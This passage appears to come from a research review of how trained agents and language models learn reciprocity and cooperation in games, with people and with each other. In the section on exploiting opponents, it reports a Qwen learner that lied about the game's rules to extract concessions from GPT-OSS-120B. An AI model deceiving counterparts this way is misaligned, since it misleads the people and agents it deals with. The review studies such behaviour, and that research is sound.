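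| Advantage Alignment and greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The second row is good evidence of reciprocity toward a stranger. In Split No-Comm, a player that cooperated for one round and was greedy for the other nine would average about 81 against a greedy opponent's 88. The agents' results are close to this, so they apparently needed only about one round to recognise the greedy player. Greedy players did take advantage of the models trained on the sum of both rewards (last row), much as the bots took advantage of Melting Pot's shared-reward agents, even though these models earned 49.9 out of a possible 50 with copies of themselves in Trust-and-Split.

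The third row looks less like tit-for-tat. The agents took more than their share from a cooperator that wouldn't retaliate, earning 134 points to its 102.7 in Split No-Comm. But two of the eight training runs in these averages ended in greedy play. If the agents from those two runs treated the cooperator as a constantly greedy player would, the agents from the other six averaged about 131 points to its 114, and the greedy runs would account for a little under half of the gap. The same calculation for Trust-and-Split gives about 43 points to each side, so the agents from the six successful runs may not have exploited the cooperator there at all.

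Piche and colleagues attribute the failed runs partly to a mismatch that developed between the probabilities the training software computed for the model's outputs and those under which the model had produced them. The updates then became unreliable, and the model's language began to drift. When they applied the method to a model from another family, Olmo3 7B, in Trust-and-Split without adjusting the settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The evidence that this method teaches reciprocity therefore comes from one family of models.

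A simpler approach is to tell a model to reciprocate. Untrained Qwen models told to play tit-for-tat roughly did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but they didn't achieve robust cooperation in the splitting games, even though the prompts defined cooperation and defection.

Piche and colleagues paired learned agents only with agents of the same seed number, so an Advantage Alignment agent met its own copy but never a reciprocator from another run. This omission matters because Stastny and colleagues' reciprocators struggled most when paired with reciprocators that had learned a different standard of fairness. The same problem could arise here if one agent regards half the balls as a fair request while another expects to take turns.

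### Opponents that learn to exploit

A fixed test opponent can't search for an agent's weaknesses, so Piche and colleagues froze a model and trained a new Qwen learner to earn as much as possible against it in Trust-and-Split.

The learner began to profit against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, after about 50 training steps, and its lead kept growing. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and the other player held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and the other player should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In the exchange that Piche and colleagues examined, it reasoned about the arithmetic but did not consider that the other player might be lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, showed a similar pattern after about 150 steps.

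Learners that faced a frozen Advantage Alignment agent couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate instead. Morri and colleagues' frozen reciprocator also led a new partner to cooperate. Facing a learner is a harder test than playing a script, because the learner has many games in which to find a weakness. The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is uneven, though, because the Advantage Alignment agent was trained on this game at length, while the larger model had only a prompt. The new learners also started from the same Qwen model as the agent they faced, so their negotiating style may have resembled what the agent met in training.

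### Why a buffer of past selves wasn't enough

Piche and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and trained each version three times. The table shows average points per round in self-play. Players that always act greedily would earn 1, 82.5 and 27.5.

| Training method | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
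| Without comparing games from the same seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The third row concerns how the researchers estimated advantages. They normally run several games from the same random seed, with the same item values or hands, and compare each result with the average of the others. Any difference must then come from what the players did. Without this comparison, lucky or unlucky hands hid the effects of the players' choices in Trust-and-Split, and the model learned little.

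In the last row, the agents still trained against their past selves, but every run turned greedy. A buffer of past selves contains only behaviour that the learner has already tried. As the learner becomes greedier, so do the versions it adds to the buffer, and its best response to greedy partners is to be greedy too. Weis and colleagues found that selfish learners can come to cooperate through varied partners alone, but their mixture included random strategies that stayed in it however the learner changed, so the learner always had a reason to adapt to its partner.

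The results for Split No-Comm fit this explanation. In that game, neither the Advantage Alignment term nor the buffer worked alone. Once the term has produced some reciprocating versions of the agent, the buffer can keep them as opponents after the current agent starts to drift. In the other two games, the term worked about as well without the buffer. Piche and colleagues didn't try a wider mixture of partners, so it is only a guess that one would have produced cooperation without the term. Weis and colleagues' learners were also small networks, not language models.

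### From one game to another

Piche and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game. A language model can read the rules of a new game, so researchers can also test whether training in one dilemma affects its behaviour in others.

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) trained a model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral theories. One reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and another was the sum of both players' payoffs. The researchers then tested the model in four other simple games with new names for the actions.

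The norm against betraying cooperators carried over. The model trained on total payoff also kept cooperating, even in games where another action would have produced a higher total. It seems to have learned to choose the action that looks cooperative rather than to work out which one helps most. Swapping the action labels during training also changed how the models behaved later, which suggests that they had learned something about the labels as well as the payoffs.

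*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to establish that the model had generalised. In all of them, two players each choose between two actions. The objection is fair, but testing on similar games can still reveal a failure to transfer, as it did for the model trained on total payoff.

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper, reports transfer to settings much less like those used in training. Its models trained only on games about numbers, with moral rewards but no moral language. After training, they took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments unrelated to those games. The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a common pool, and only when the difficulty of the games suited the model's ability. Training on pairwise games of reciprocity didn't produce it.

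This result is some evidence that reciprocity itself won't generalise widely. One possible explanation is that a model can do well in a pairwise game by copying its partner's last move, a rule it can't apply in an environment without such a partner. In a public goods game, a contribution affects everyone, so training may teach the model to consider its effects on others. However, a model that takes fewer harmful actions isn't necessarily reciprocating, because it could avoid harm regardless of how others treat it.

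### The Concordia contest

A contest in 2024 made both the situation and the partners unfamiliar. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a game master describes events to the players and decides the results of what they try to do. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published in December 2025, describes the contest's five kinds of social situation:

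- friends choosing a pub, with different favourites and unexpected closures
- merchants haggling over the price of fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike, which helps everyone if enough of them join
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show, who talk before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B. Each team wrote a program around the model that could organise the agent's memory, do calculations and decide what to ask the model. The agents were therefore mostly products of design and prompting, and hadn't learned to cooperate by training together. Their results show what a language model's existing tendencies can achieve with unfamiliar partners, but not whether learned reciprocity carries over to them.

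The contest used Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes, with unfamiliar co-players the organisers modelled on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. Most scenarios rewarded agents for finding mutual gains, though some included co-players that offered no chance to cooperate. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 new ones that varied the time, place and number of players. The best entries also played one another.

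Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent", and most of the others did about as well as the baseline or worse. Scores varied widely between scenarios, with an average close to 0.9 in one.

Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each situation with the skills it seemed to need. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents had to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Discouraging antisocial behaviour is the skill closest to reciprocity, because it includes responding to people who don't do their share. Agents also lost track of their goals, made selfish choices and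 sometimes departed from the strategy their designers had written.

Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so some designs may have fit particular situations too closely. The low scores may also reflect the limits of Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024 that sometimes failed to produce meaningful output.

*CoopEval*, a more recent test of prompted models, paired six models in every combination. Players met either the same partner repeatedly or a new partner each round, with records of how that partner had played. Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation sustained by repetition fell drastically when co-players varied. They also proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium in both versions, so self-interested players did not have to defect on strangers. The models cooperated most when they could agree on payments that depended on each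 other's actions, or hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. Both arrangements reduce a player's need to trust a stranger to return a favour.

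## Do agents trained with one another cooperate with people?

People make mistakes, hold grudges and change their minds, and they may know that their partner is a machine. Most experiments that pair trained agents with people use shared-reward games such as Overcooked, which test coordination. Far fewer use games that can test reciprocity, in which a player can gain at the partner's expense.

### Cooking with people

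Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the game Overcooked to this research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Their self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained with a network that imitated human players did better with people, though by a smaller margin than with the imitation network.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer methods. Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people online to play with their agent, which had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens. Each person worked in one of two kitchens and played a short game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. The new agent scored highest in both kitchens. On a five-point scale, people also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way than the others.

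The agent's network seems to have formed a rough estimate of how skilled its partner was. Zhang and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal state during games with AI partners from different stages of training, then applied the classifier to games with people. On average, the people it classed as most skilled reported the most experience with Overcooked. With AI partners, the agent adjusted its play to the partner's skill, which is different from reciprocating. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was fully trained, but took the onion to a fuller pot if the partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

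In the other study, Kang and colleagues had 40 people each play 35 one-minute games, covering seven kinds of agent in five kitchens. The players didn't know which kind of agent they were playing with. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen, had the fewest collisions per delivery and received the best ratings for teamwork. The table compares six of the methods by their average scores with agents from other training runs and by the number of soups they delivered with people. In E3T, training partners make random moves 30% of the time.

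| Method | Average score with agents from other runs | Soups per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |

State blocking ranked first both with other agents and with people, but the rest of the two rankings differed widely. Fictitious Co-Play did much better than E3T with other agents but delivered about half as many soups as E3T with people. As in Hanabi, scores between training runs poorly predicted success with outsiders. E3T may have done well with people because its training partners' random moves prepared it for human mistakes. State blocking also adds random moves to its partners' play.

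The recordings suggest what went wrong with self-play. In one game, a person passed an ingredient across the counter, but the self-play agent ignored it, bumped into the person and carried on alone. In the same situation, the state-blocking agent took the ingredient and finished the soup.

### Diplomacy without messages

Players of Diplomacy can hardly win without allies, but they have a reason to betray them because only one player can win. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who holds 18 wins. They all write their orders at the same time and then reveal them. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including a rival's. In the version without messages, players can communicate only through these orders.

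If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of the number of centres it holds, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. A player with ten centres facing six players with four each would score 100/196, or 51%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the seven players can't all gain by cooperating, and the game as a whole isn't a social dilemma. But two allies can gain together at the others' expense, and each can then be tempted to turn on the other.

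In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. On each turn, one network proposes a short list of possible orders for every player, and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. The program then looks for an approximate equilibrium among those orders. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games.

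In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. With seven players it isn't, because the game can have many incompatible equilibria. Suppose two neighbours want to attack a third. Either can move while the other supports, but the support order has to match the move exactly. The two arrangements are rival conventions, like the levers in the lever game.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested for this by placing one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program built on human games, and "human start" is an agent that began training from an imitation of human play.

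| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average among human-like players, but SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA. Even two separate training runs of DORA produced incompatible agents. The agent that started from human play did very well among human-like players, but only because the researchers limited how far it could change. During training, it chose from orders proposed by a fixed model that imitated human players, and the researchers stopped training early.

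Without such limits, training leads agents away from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, measured how often an agent's preferred orders matched those people chose in about 630 recorded games. Matches became less frequent as training went on, even for an agent that had first been trained to imitate people. Agents that learn together can change their conventions together without losing any reward, so self-play does not reward them for keeping the human ones.

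To prevent drift, the researchers penalised agents for departing from human play. Each player maximises

expected score − λ D(π, τ)

Here τ is a fixed policy that imitates people, π is the agent's own policy, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities in π depart from those in τ. The weight λ determines how much a departure costs. Once the planning has settled, the probability of choosing an order is proportional to

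τ(order) × exp(Q(order) / λ)

where Q is the score the agent can expect after that order. Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, but B is worth 5 percentage points more. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B 94% of the time. The penalty therefore allows the agent to break with human habits when it gains enough by doing so.

In training, players draw λ at random, so the agent faces some opponents who stay close to human play and others who mostly pursue their own score. When it plans a move in a real game, it assumes the other players have a range of λ values but uses a very small one for itself. It therefore expects human-like play from them while giving more weight to its own score.

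Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of this agent, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, named for the smaller λ used in training. They entered both in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, along with DORA and BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against a fixed imitation of human players. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The ranks below adjust for the strength of opponents and cover the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games.

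| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

DORA was a mediocre player in games with people. Both versions of Diplodocus outscored every person who played more than two games. But each average score has a standard error of three or four points, so the tournament alone can't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot. Games among programs provide stronger evidence that Diplodocus is better than BRBot, since its two versions scored 28% and 29% there and BRBot scored 18%.

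Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which program had played in them. One said DORA did not "account for vindictiveness over always playing best". In a game as Turkey, it repeatedly played as though Russia wouldn't attack. Another noted that DORA attacked too many players at once without expecting them to turn against it. DORA had learned from partners that always look for the best move from the current position, which gives them no reason to hold a grudge.

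Each expert chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the program they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which. Their comments suggest that the agents didn't reciprocate reliably. One expert saw Diplodocus-Low reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes undoing its own efforts to win an ally. Another saw Diplodocus-High keep offering an alliance to a player who had declined, and frequently side with a player who was attacking it. Staying close to human play made the agents more compatible with people, but the scores don't measure whether the agents helped those who had helped them.

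### Repeated games, with and without talk

More direct evidence comes from repeated two-player games. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms across the possible types of two-player, two-action game. The most consistent was S++, which doesn't train with other agents beforehand. It works out a set of strategies from the rules of the game and learns during play which one to use. Some of these strategies propose a joint plan and punish a partner who departs from it, while others never punish. S++ chooses among them as follows:

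1. It has an aspiration level, the average payoff per round that it aims for.
2. It rules out any strategy that couldn't reach that level, then picks one of the rest.
3. It follows this strategy for m rounds and records its average payoff, R.
4. It changes the aspiration level to dᵐ × (old level) + (1 − dᵐ) × R, where d is a number between 0 and 1, and chooses again.

Suppose a player scores 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for exploiting a cooperator. With an aspiration level of 4, S++ has to try strategies that take advantage of its partner. If this leads to five rounds of mutual defection and d is 0.9, the level falls to about 2.8, which makes a cooperative strategy acceptable. S++ therefore learns to cooperate with a partner it can't exploit. Crandall and colleagues also saw it learn to bully weaker algorithms.

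S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds across four games. People paired with one another also failed to cooperate consistently, so the algorithm alone doesn't explain the low rate.

The researchers then added cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't affect the payoffs. At the start of each round, both players could choose messages from a fixed list. The new version, S#, sends messages describing its current strategy and favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. In the final study, 66 people played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a turn-taking game without seeing who their partner was. Cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when people played each other and when they played S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person, although it sent more threats and expressions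 of hate, and less praise, than people did.

Two copies of S# still cooperated more than any pairing that included a person. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to the fact that many people broke off cooperation after it was established, which almost always lowered their own earnings, and many broke some of their promises. S# rarely did either. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had kept their promises and continued to cooperate.

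*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* reports that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't send messages. In the study's block-sharing game, players could choose an arrangement that was safe and fair but inefficient, one that was fair and efficient but riskier, or one that was efficient but favoured one player. Without messages, people tended to avoid risk and unfairness, while the algorithms prioritised efficiency. An algorithm aiming for the efficient arrangement may treat a person's cautious play as uncooperative.

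These results show that a machine can reciprocate people's cooperation, but S# relies on strategies that its designers specified. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), McKee, Bai and Fiske instead used reinforcement learning to train agents to play Coins, and had about 500 people play with them. People's impressions of an agent's warmth and competence were better than the score at predicting whether they wanted to play with it again. Because the main findings concern these impressions, they leave open whether an agent that had learned to reciprocate with other agents would respond in the same way to people.

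### People who exploit cooperative machines

People may not reciprocate when a machine cooperates with them. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had people in the United States play single-round games, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with either a person or an AI agent. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. In both games, the AI agent cooperated as often as people had in the same position.

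Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the experiment in Japan. The table shows how many participants cooperated with each kind of partner.

| Game and country | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
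| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The trust game gives the clearest evidence of exploitation. Second players decided after their partner had trusted them, so fear of betrayal can't explain why so many Americans took all the points. Americans who had exploited an AI agent also reported little guilt, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

The gap between human and AI partners was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States. It is less certain whether Japanese participants treat the two alike. Karpus and colleagues found no significant difference, but the figures for human and AI partners differed by ten percentage points in the trust game, and a sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

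People may also think that exploiting a machine harms nobody. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* varied who received the machine's earnings. When the money went to no one, or to the machine itself, participants' concern for their partner mostly disappeared. Many participants treated the machine as they would a person only when a human received its earnings. People's willingness to take points from a machine in a laboratory may therefore be poor evidence of how they would treat a machine that acts for somebody else.

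People who exploit a machine in a single round may still respond to how it behaves over many rounds. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, participants played repeatedly with a scripted partner that they believed to be either a bot or a person. Controlling for that belief, their odds of cooperating were about 2.5 times as high with a tit-for-tat partner as with one that chose at random, and 2.3 times as high with one that always cooperated. Participants therefore didn't readily exploit an unconditional cooperator. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* cites an earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people cooperated less with robots than with other people but reciprocated just as much.

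### Does it matter whether people know?

An agent's success with people can depend on whether they know it is a machine, because they may treat machines differently. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, paired people with a bot or another person in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and told some participants the truth about their partner but lied to others. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Participants remained biased against bots even after seeing them cooperate.

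Later studies suggest that how much cooperation falls when people are told their partner is a machine depends on the machine's behaviour and on the game. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people knew whether they were playing with a person or a language-model agent. They cooperated with agents designed to act fairly about as often as with people, but less often with selfish agents and with agents that nearly always cooperated. Participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds, so the fair agents couldn't reward or punish them later. Partners exchanged messages before each decision, and the fair agents may have used these to encourage cooperation.

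Telling people which players were bots made no clear difference in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, where people and bots shared resources across a network. The researchers labelled the bots in an extra experiment with 128 people. In groups with reciprocating bots, average wealth was 248 with the labels and 228 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

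### Why a reciprocator may misread people

Baker, Weis and colleagues, and Piche and colleagues tested their reciprocating agents only with other programs. We can therefore only infer how those agents would treat people, but the human experiments suggest several ways they could go wrong.

One is that an agent accustomed to precise partners may take a slip for a betrayal. Suppose 80% of partners are cooperators who defect by mistake in 5% of rounds, and the other 20% are opportunists who defect half the time. After a partner's first defection, the chance that it is an opportunist is

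(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 71%

If the partner then cooperates twice, the chance falls to 41%, and the agent has good reason to try cooperating again. An agent trained with programs that slip only once in a thousand rounds would put the chance at 99% after the same defection and at 97% after the two rounds of cooperation. By then, it would probably have retaliated against someone who had defected by pressing the wrong key.

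Retaliation does more harm when the person also retaliates. Suppose a person returns every defection and the agent forgives each one with probability q. If nobody slips again, a single mistake by the person leads to (2 − q)/q defections on average, counting the mistake itself. That is 3 if the agent forgives half the time and 19 if it forgives one time in ten. An agent whose partners rarely slip has little incentive to learn forgiveness, because being unforgiving seldom lowers its reward in training.

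People can also be less forgiving than a program predicts, as DORA's opponents were, or leave a profitable arrangement for no obvious reason, as Crandall and colleagues' participants did. A person might defect by mistake, in revenge for something ten rounds earlier, or to test what the agent will tolerate. An agent that remembers only the last round can't tell these cases apart. An agent with a longer memory still has to learn to recognize human grudges and tests, which it may never encounter when training with copies of itself.

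An agent with opportunistic partners should instead be less forgiving, since forgiveness makes it easier to exploit. In the trust game, a machine earns 30 points by ending the game. If it trusts its partner, it earns 70 points when the partner cooperates and nothing otherwise, so trusting earns more on average only if more than 43% of partners cooperate. At the rates Karpus and colleagues report, a machine whose partners know it is a machine would average 24 points by trusting American participants and 39 by trusting Japanese ones. A machine trained with American partners would therefore learn not to trust, and would miss the gains from cooperating with most Japanese partners.

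## Do trained cooperators have a general disposition to help, or only a strategy that pays?

A machine that trusts people only when doing so benefits it is following a strategy. If it also helped when helping left it worse off, that would be evidence of a prosocial disposition. Few experiments have tested trained agents in that situation, so much of the evidence on whether reciprocity can develop into a general disposition to help comes from simulated evolution and from experiments with people.

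### How to tell a disposition from a strategy

A self-interested agent will give up a lot to help a partner if it expects help in return. Suppose we vary c, the number of points an agent gives up by cooperating in Baker's game, where cooperating gives the partner 4 points and there is a 0.9 chance of another round. With a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating is in the agent's interest as long as c is no more than 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. An agent that keeps helping as c rises from 2 to 3 may therefore be acting only in its own interest.

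A self-interested agent won't give up any points to help its partner in a round it knows to be the last, because the partner can't repay it. An agent that values each of its partner's points at half of one of its own will still give up as many as 2 points to give its partner 4. Raising the number of points an agent must give up to help in a known last round therefore measures how much it values its partner's welfare. Raising that number without revealing the last round, or revealing the last round without raising the number, would show less.

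A partner who can't retaliate serves the same purpose as a last round. Economists use the dictator game for this, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Testing an agent in new games helps distinguish a disposition to help from a habit of choosing whatever looked like cooperation in training. An agent disposed to help should choose whatever benefits its partner, even if that means a different action. Tennant and colleagues' model trained on total payoff had such a habit, since it kept choosing the cooperative-looking action in games where another action would have helped more.

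All of these tests assume that the agent can detect the change in its situation. A network never trained with a known last round may behave as usual because it doesn't detect the difference. The experimenter needs to check that the agent responds to the number of rounds left, or to a larger loss of points, when its choices affect only its own points.

People's behaviour suggests that repeated games are a poor place to look for a disposition to help when cooperating is in the players' own interest, because generous and selfish people then behave alike. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) had 168 people play the dictator game and then two sets of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the long games, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, and people who had given money as dictators cooperated no more than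 people who had given nothing. The givers cooperated more only in the short games, where the chance was 1/8, below the 1/4 that tit-for-tat needs to sustain cooperation with those payoffs.

### Measuring an agent's helpfulness by its cost

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether trained agents keep helping when it requires a greater sacrifice. The study adapted a Melting Pot world in which a tall agent and a short agent look for red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can digest both colours, but it can't tell them apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees, and only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs succeed.

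The short agent can't see which plants are too tall for it, so it reaches for fruit it can't get. These failed attempts can show the tall agent which fruit it wants. Mao and colleagues counted an act of help when three things happened in order:

1. The short agent tried to pick a yellow fruit and failed.
2. The tall agent picked that fruit and dropped it.
3. The short agent picked it up and ate it.

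To vary how much a tall agent gave up by helping, the researchers put a strip of desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. A wider desert meant a longer detour with nothing to eat on the way. In training, the width was 0 or an odd number up to 15. In the tests, it was an even number up to 20, so some widths fell between those used in training and others were larger. The agents' networks were fixed during the tests, but their memory let them adjust to each new width.

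Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, which differed only in how much they lost by getting ahead of the short agent:

reward = own fruit − β × max(own recent total − short agent's recent total, 0)

The weight β was 0.75 for agent A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. The short agents were rewarded only for their own fruit. As the desert widened and made helping harder, helping declined at different rates. A consistently helped more than B, and C stopped helping altogether.

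One objection is that the most persistent helper also had the largest reward for helping. In the formula, a fruit adds 1 to an agent's recent total when the agent eats it, 0.975 a step later, and so on, which adds up to 40 over time. If later rewards count in full, each fruit the short agent eats therefore spares the tall agent up to 40β in penalties, as long as the tall agent stays ahead. That is up to 30 points for A, 20 for B and 10 for C, while eating a fruit itself earns the tall agent only 1 point before any penalty, so helping was hardly a sacrifice in terms of the reward the agents were maximising.

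The result is still useful as a check on the method. A test that couldn't pick out agents whose rewards depended on another agent's welfare would be unlikely to detect a subtler disposition. But the result isn't evidence that a disposition to help can develop from reciprocity, because the short agent couldn't repay the tall one. To test that, one could train the tall agent with a partner that can return favours, rewarding the tall agent only for its own fruit, and then remove the partner's ability to return them.

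Mao and colleagues also require that an agent respond normally to costs when nobody else's welfare is involved, because an agent that ignores all costs would seem kind on this test. They didn't run that comparison, so they say the experiment doesn't yet support any conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They also doubt that their agents would behave differently without the short agent there. A tall agent might still cross the desert and drop fruit.

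### How a strategy could turn into generosity

Natural selection can favour generosity toward strangers even when its only benefit is repayment. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, start from the observation that people can rarely be sure they will never meet someone again. Someone who defects at the start of what could have been a long relationship may lose much more than the small amount lost by cooperating in what turns out to be a one-off encounter.

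Suppose an agent plays games with Baker's payoffs (T=4, R=2, P=0, S=−2). A share r of encounters last one round, and the others have a 0.9 chance of continuing after each round. A share q of partners play tit-for-tat, and the rest always defect. The agent can't tell in advance which kind of encounter or partner it has.

Cooperating in the first round costs the agent 2 points, whatever its partner does. In return it can expect 18 points from later rounds, but only if the encounter is a continuing one and the partner reciprocates. The chance of both is q(1−r). Tit-for-tat therefore beats constant defection when

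18q(1−r) > 2, or q(1−r) > 1/9

With no one-off encounters, this reduces to the earlier condition that more than one partner in nine must reciprocate. If half of all partners reciprocate, the agent should start by cooperating even when 77% of its encounters are one-off. If all partners reciprocate, that figure rises to 88%. An observer who saw only the one-off encounters would see the agent repeatedly give up 2 points to help strangers who never returned the help.

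Delton and colleagues simulated the evolution of such agents over 10,000 generations. Each agent received an unreliable cue about whether its encounter would be one-off, then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. In one set of simulations, agents drew the best possible conclusion from the cue, and evolution determined how often they cooperated when they believed the encounter was one-off, starting from a first generation that almost never did.

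The table shows how often their descendants cooperated despite that belief. The partner gained three times what the cooperator gave up, and half of all encounters were one-off.

| Chance that a "one-off" belief is wrong | Average length of repeated encounters | Cooperation despite the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

The same reasoning explains the drop in the last row. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and ten rounds on average, the later rounds of mutual cooperation are worth 18 times the cost of the first move. Cooperation therefore raises an agent's expected payoff if the chance of a continuing encounter with a reciprocator is above 1/18, or 5.6%. A 7% chance that the encounter will continue is barely enough, even if most partners reciprocate.

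In these simulations, a single number set how often an agent cooperated whenever it believed an encounter was one-off. An agent that was almost certain of this was therefore as generous as one that only leaned towards it. Evolution had tuned the number to the average case, but the agent also applied it when cooperating was clearly a loss. A strategy could plausibly become a disposition in this way, because the rule is too coarse to separate situations where helping benefits the agent from those where it doesn't.

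In a second set of simulations, agents always defected when they classified an encounter as one-off, but the amount of evidence they needed to do so could evolve. They evolved to require very strong evidence. In a typical case, they cooperated in about 60% of one-off encounters and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

These agents had only two options, but a learning agent has more. It could defect in the first round and then cooperate if its partner had cooperated. Compared with cooperating first, this loses only 1.6 points in a continuing encounter with a tit-for-tat partner and gains 2 points in every other encounter. When this option is available, cooperating first is best only if q(1−r) is above 5/9. Even if every partner reciprocates, the agent should stop cooperating first once 45% of encounters are one-off. If partners never forgive a first defection, the threshold returns to 1/9.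 The case for generosity therefore depends on both uncertainty about the future and how hard it is to repair a bad start.

### When the agent can tell

Better information removes this kind of generosity, and a small improvement can be enough. Suppose that half of all encounters are one-off, half of all partners reciprocate, and a signal identifies the kind of encounter correctly with probability a. After a "one-off" signal, the chance that the encounter will continue is 1−a, so tit-for-tat does better than constant defection only if ½(1−a) is above 1/9. If the signal is right 75% of the time, the agent should ignore it and cooperate with everybody. If it is right 80% of the time, the agent should defect whenever it gets a "one-off" signal, which happens in 80% of one-off encounters.

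Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, accept that, on this account, someone who knew for certain that an encounter was one-off should never cooperate. They think people leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again because human minds developed in conditions where such certainty was almost never available. Other researchers think that human generosity also required competition between groups, so repeated encounters may not fully explain generosity even in people.

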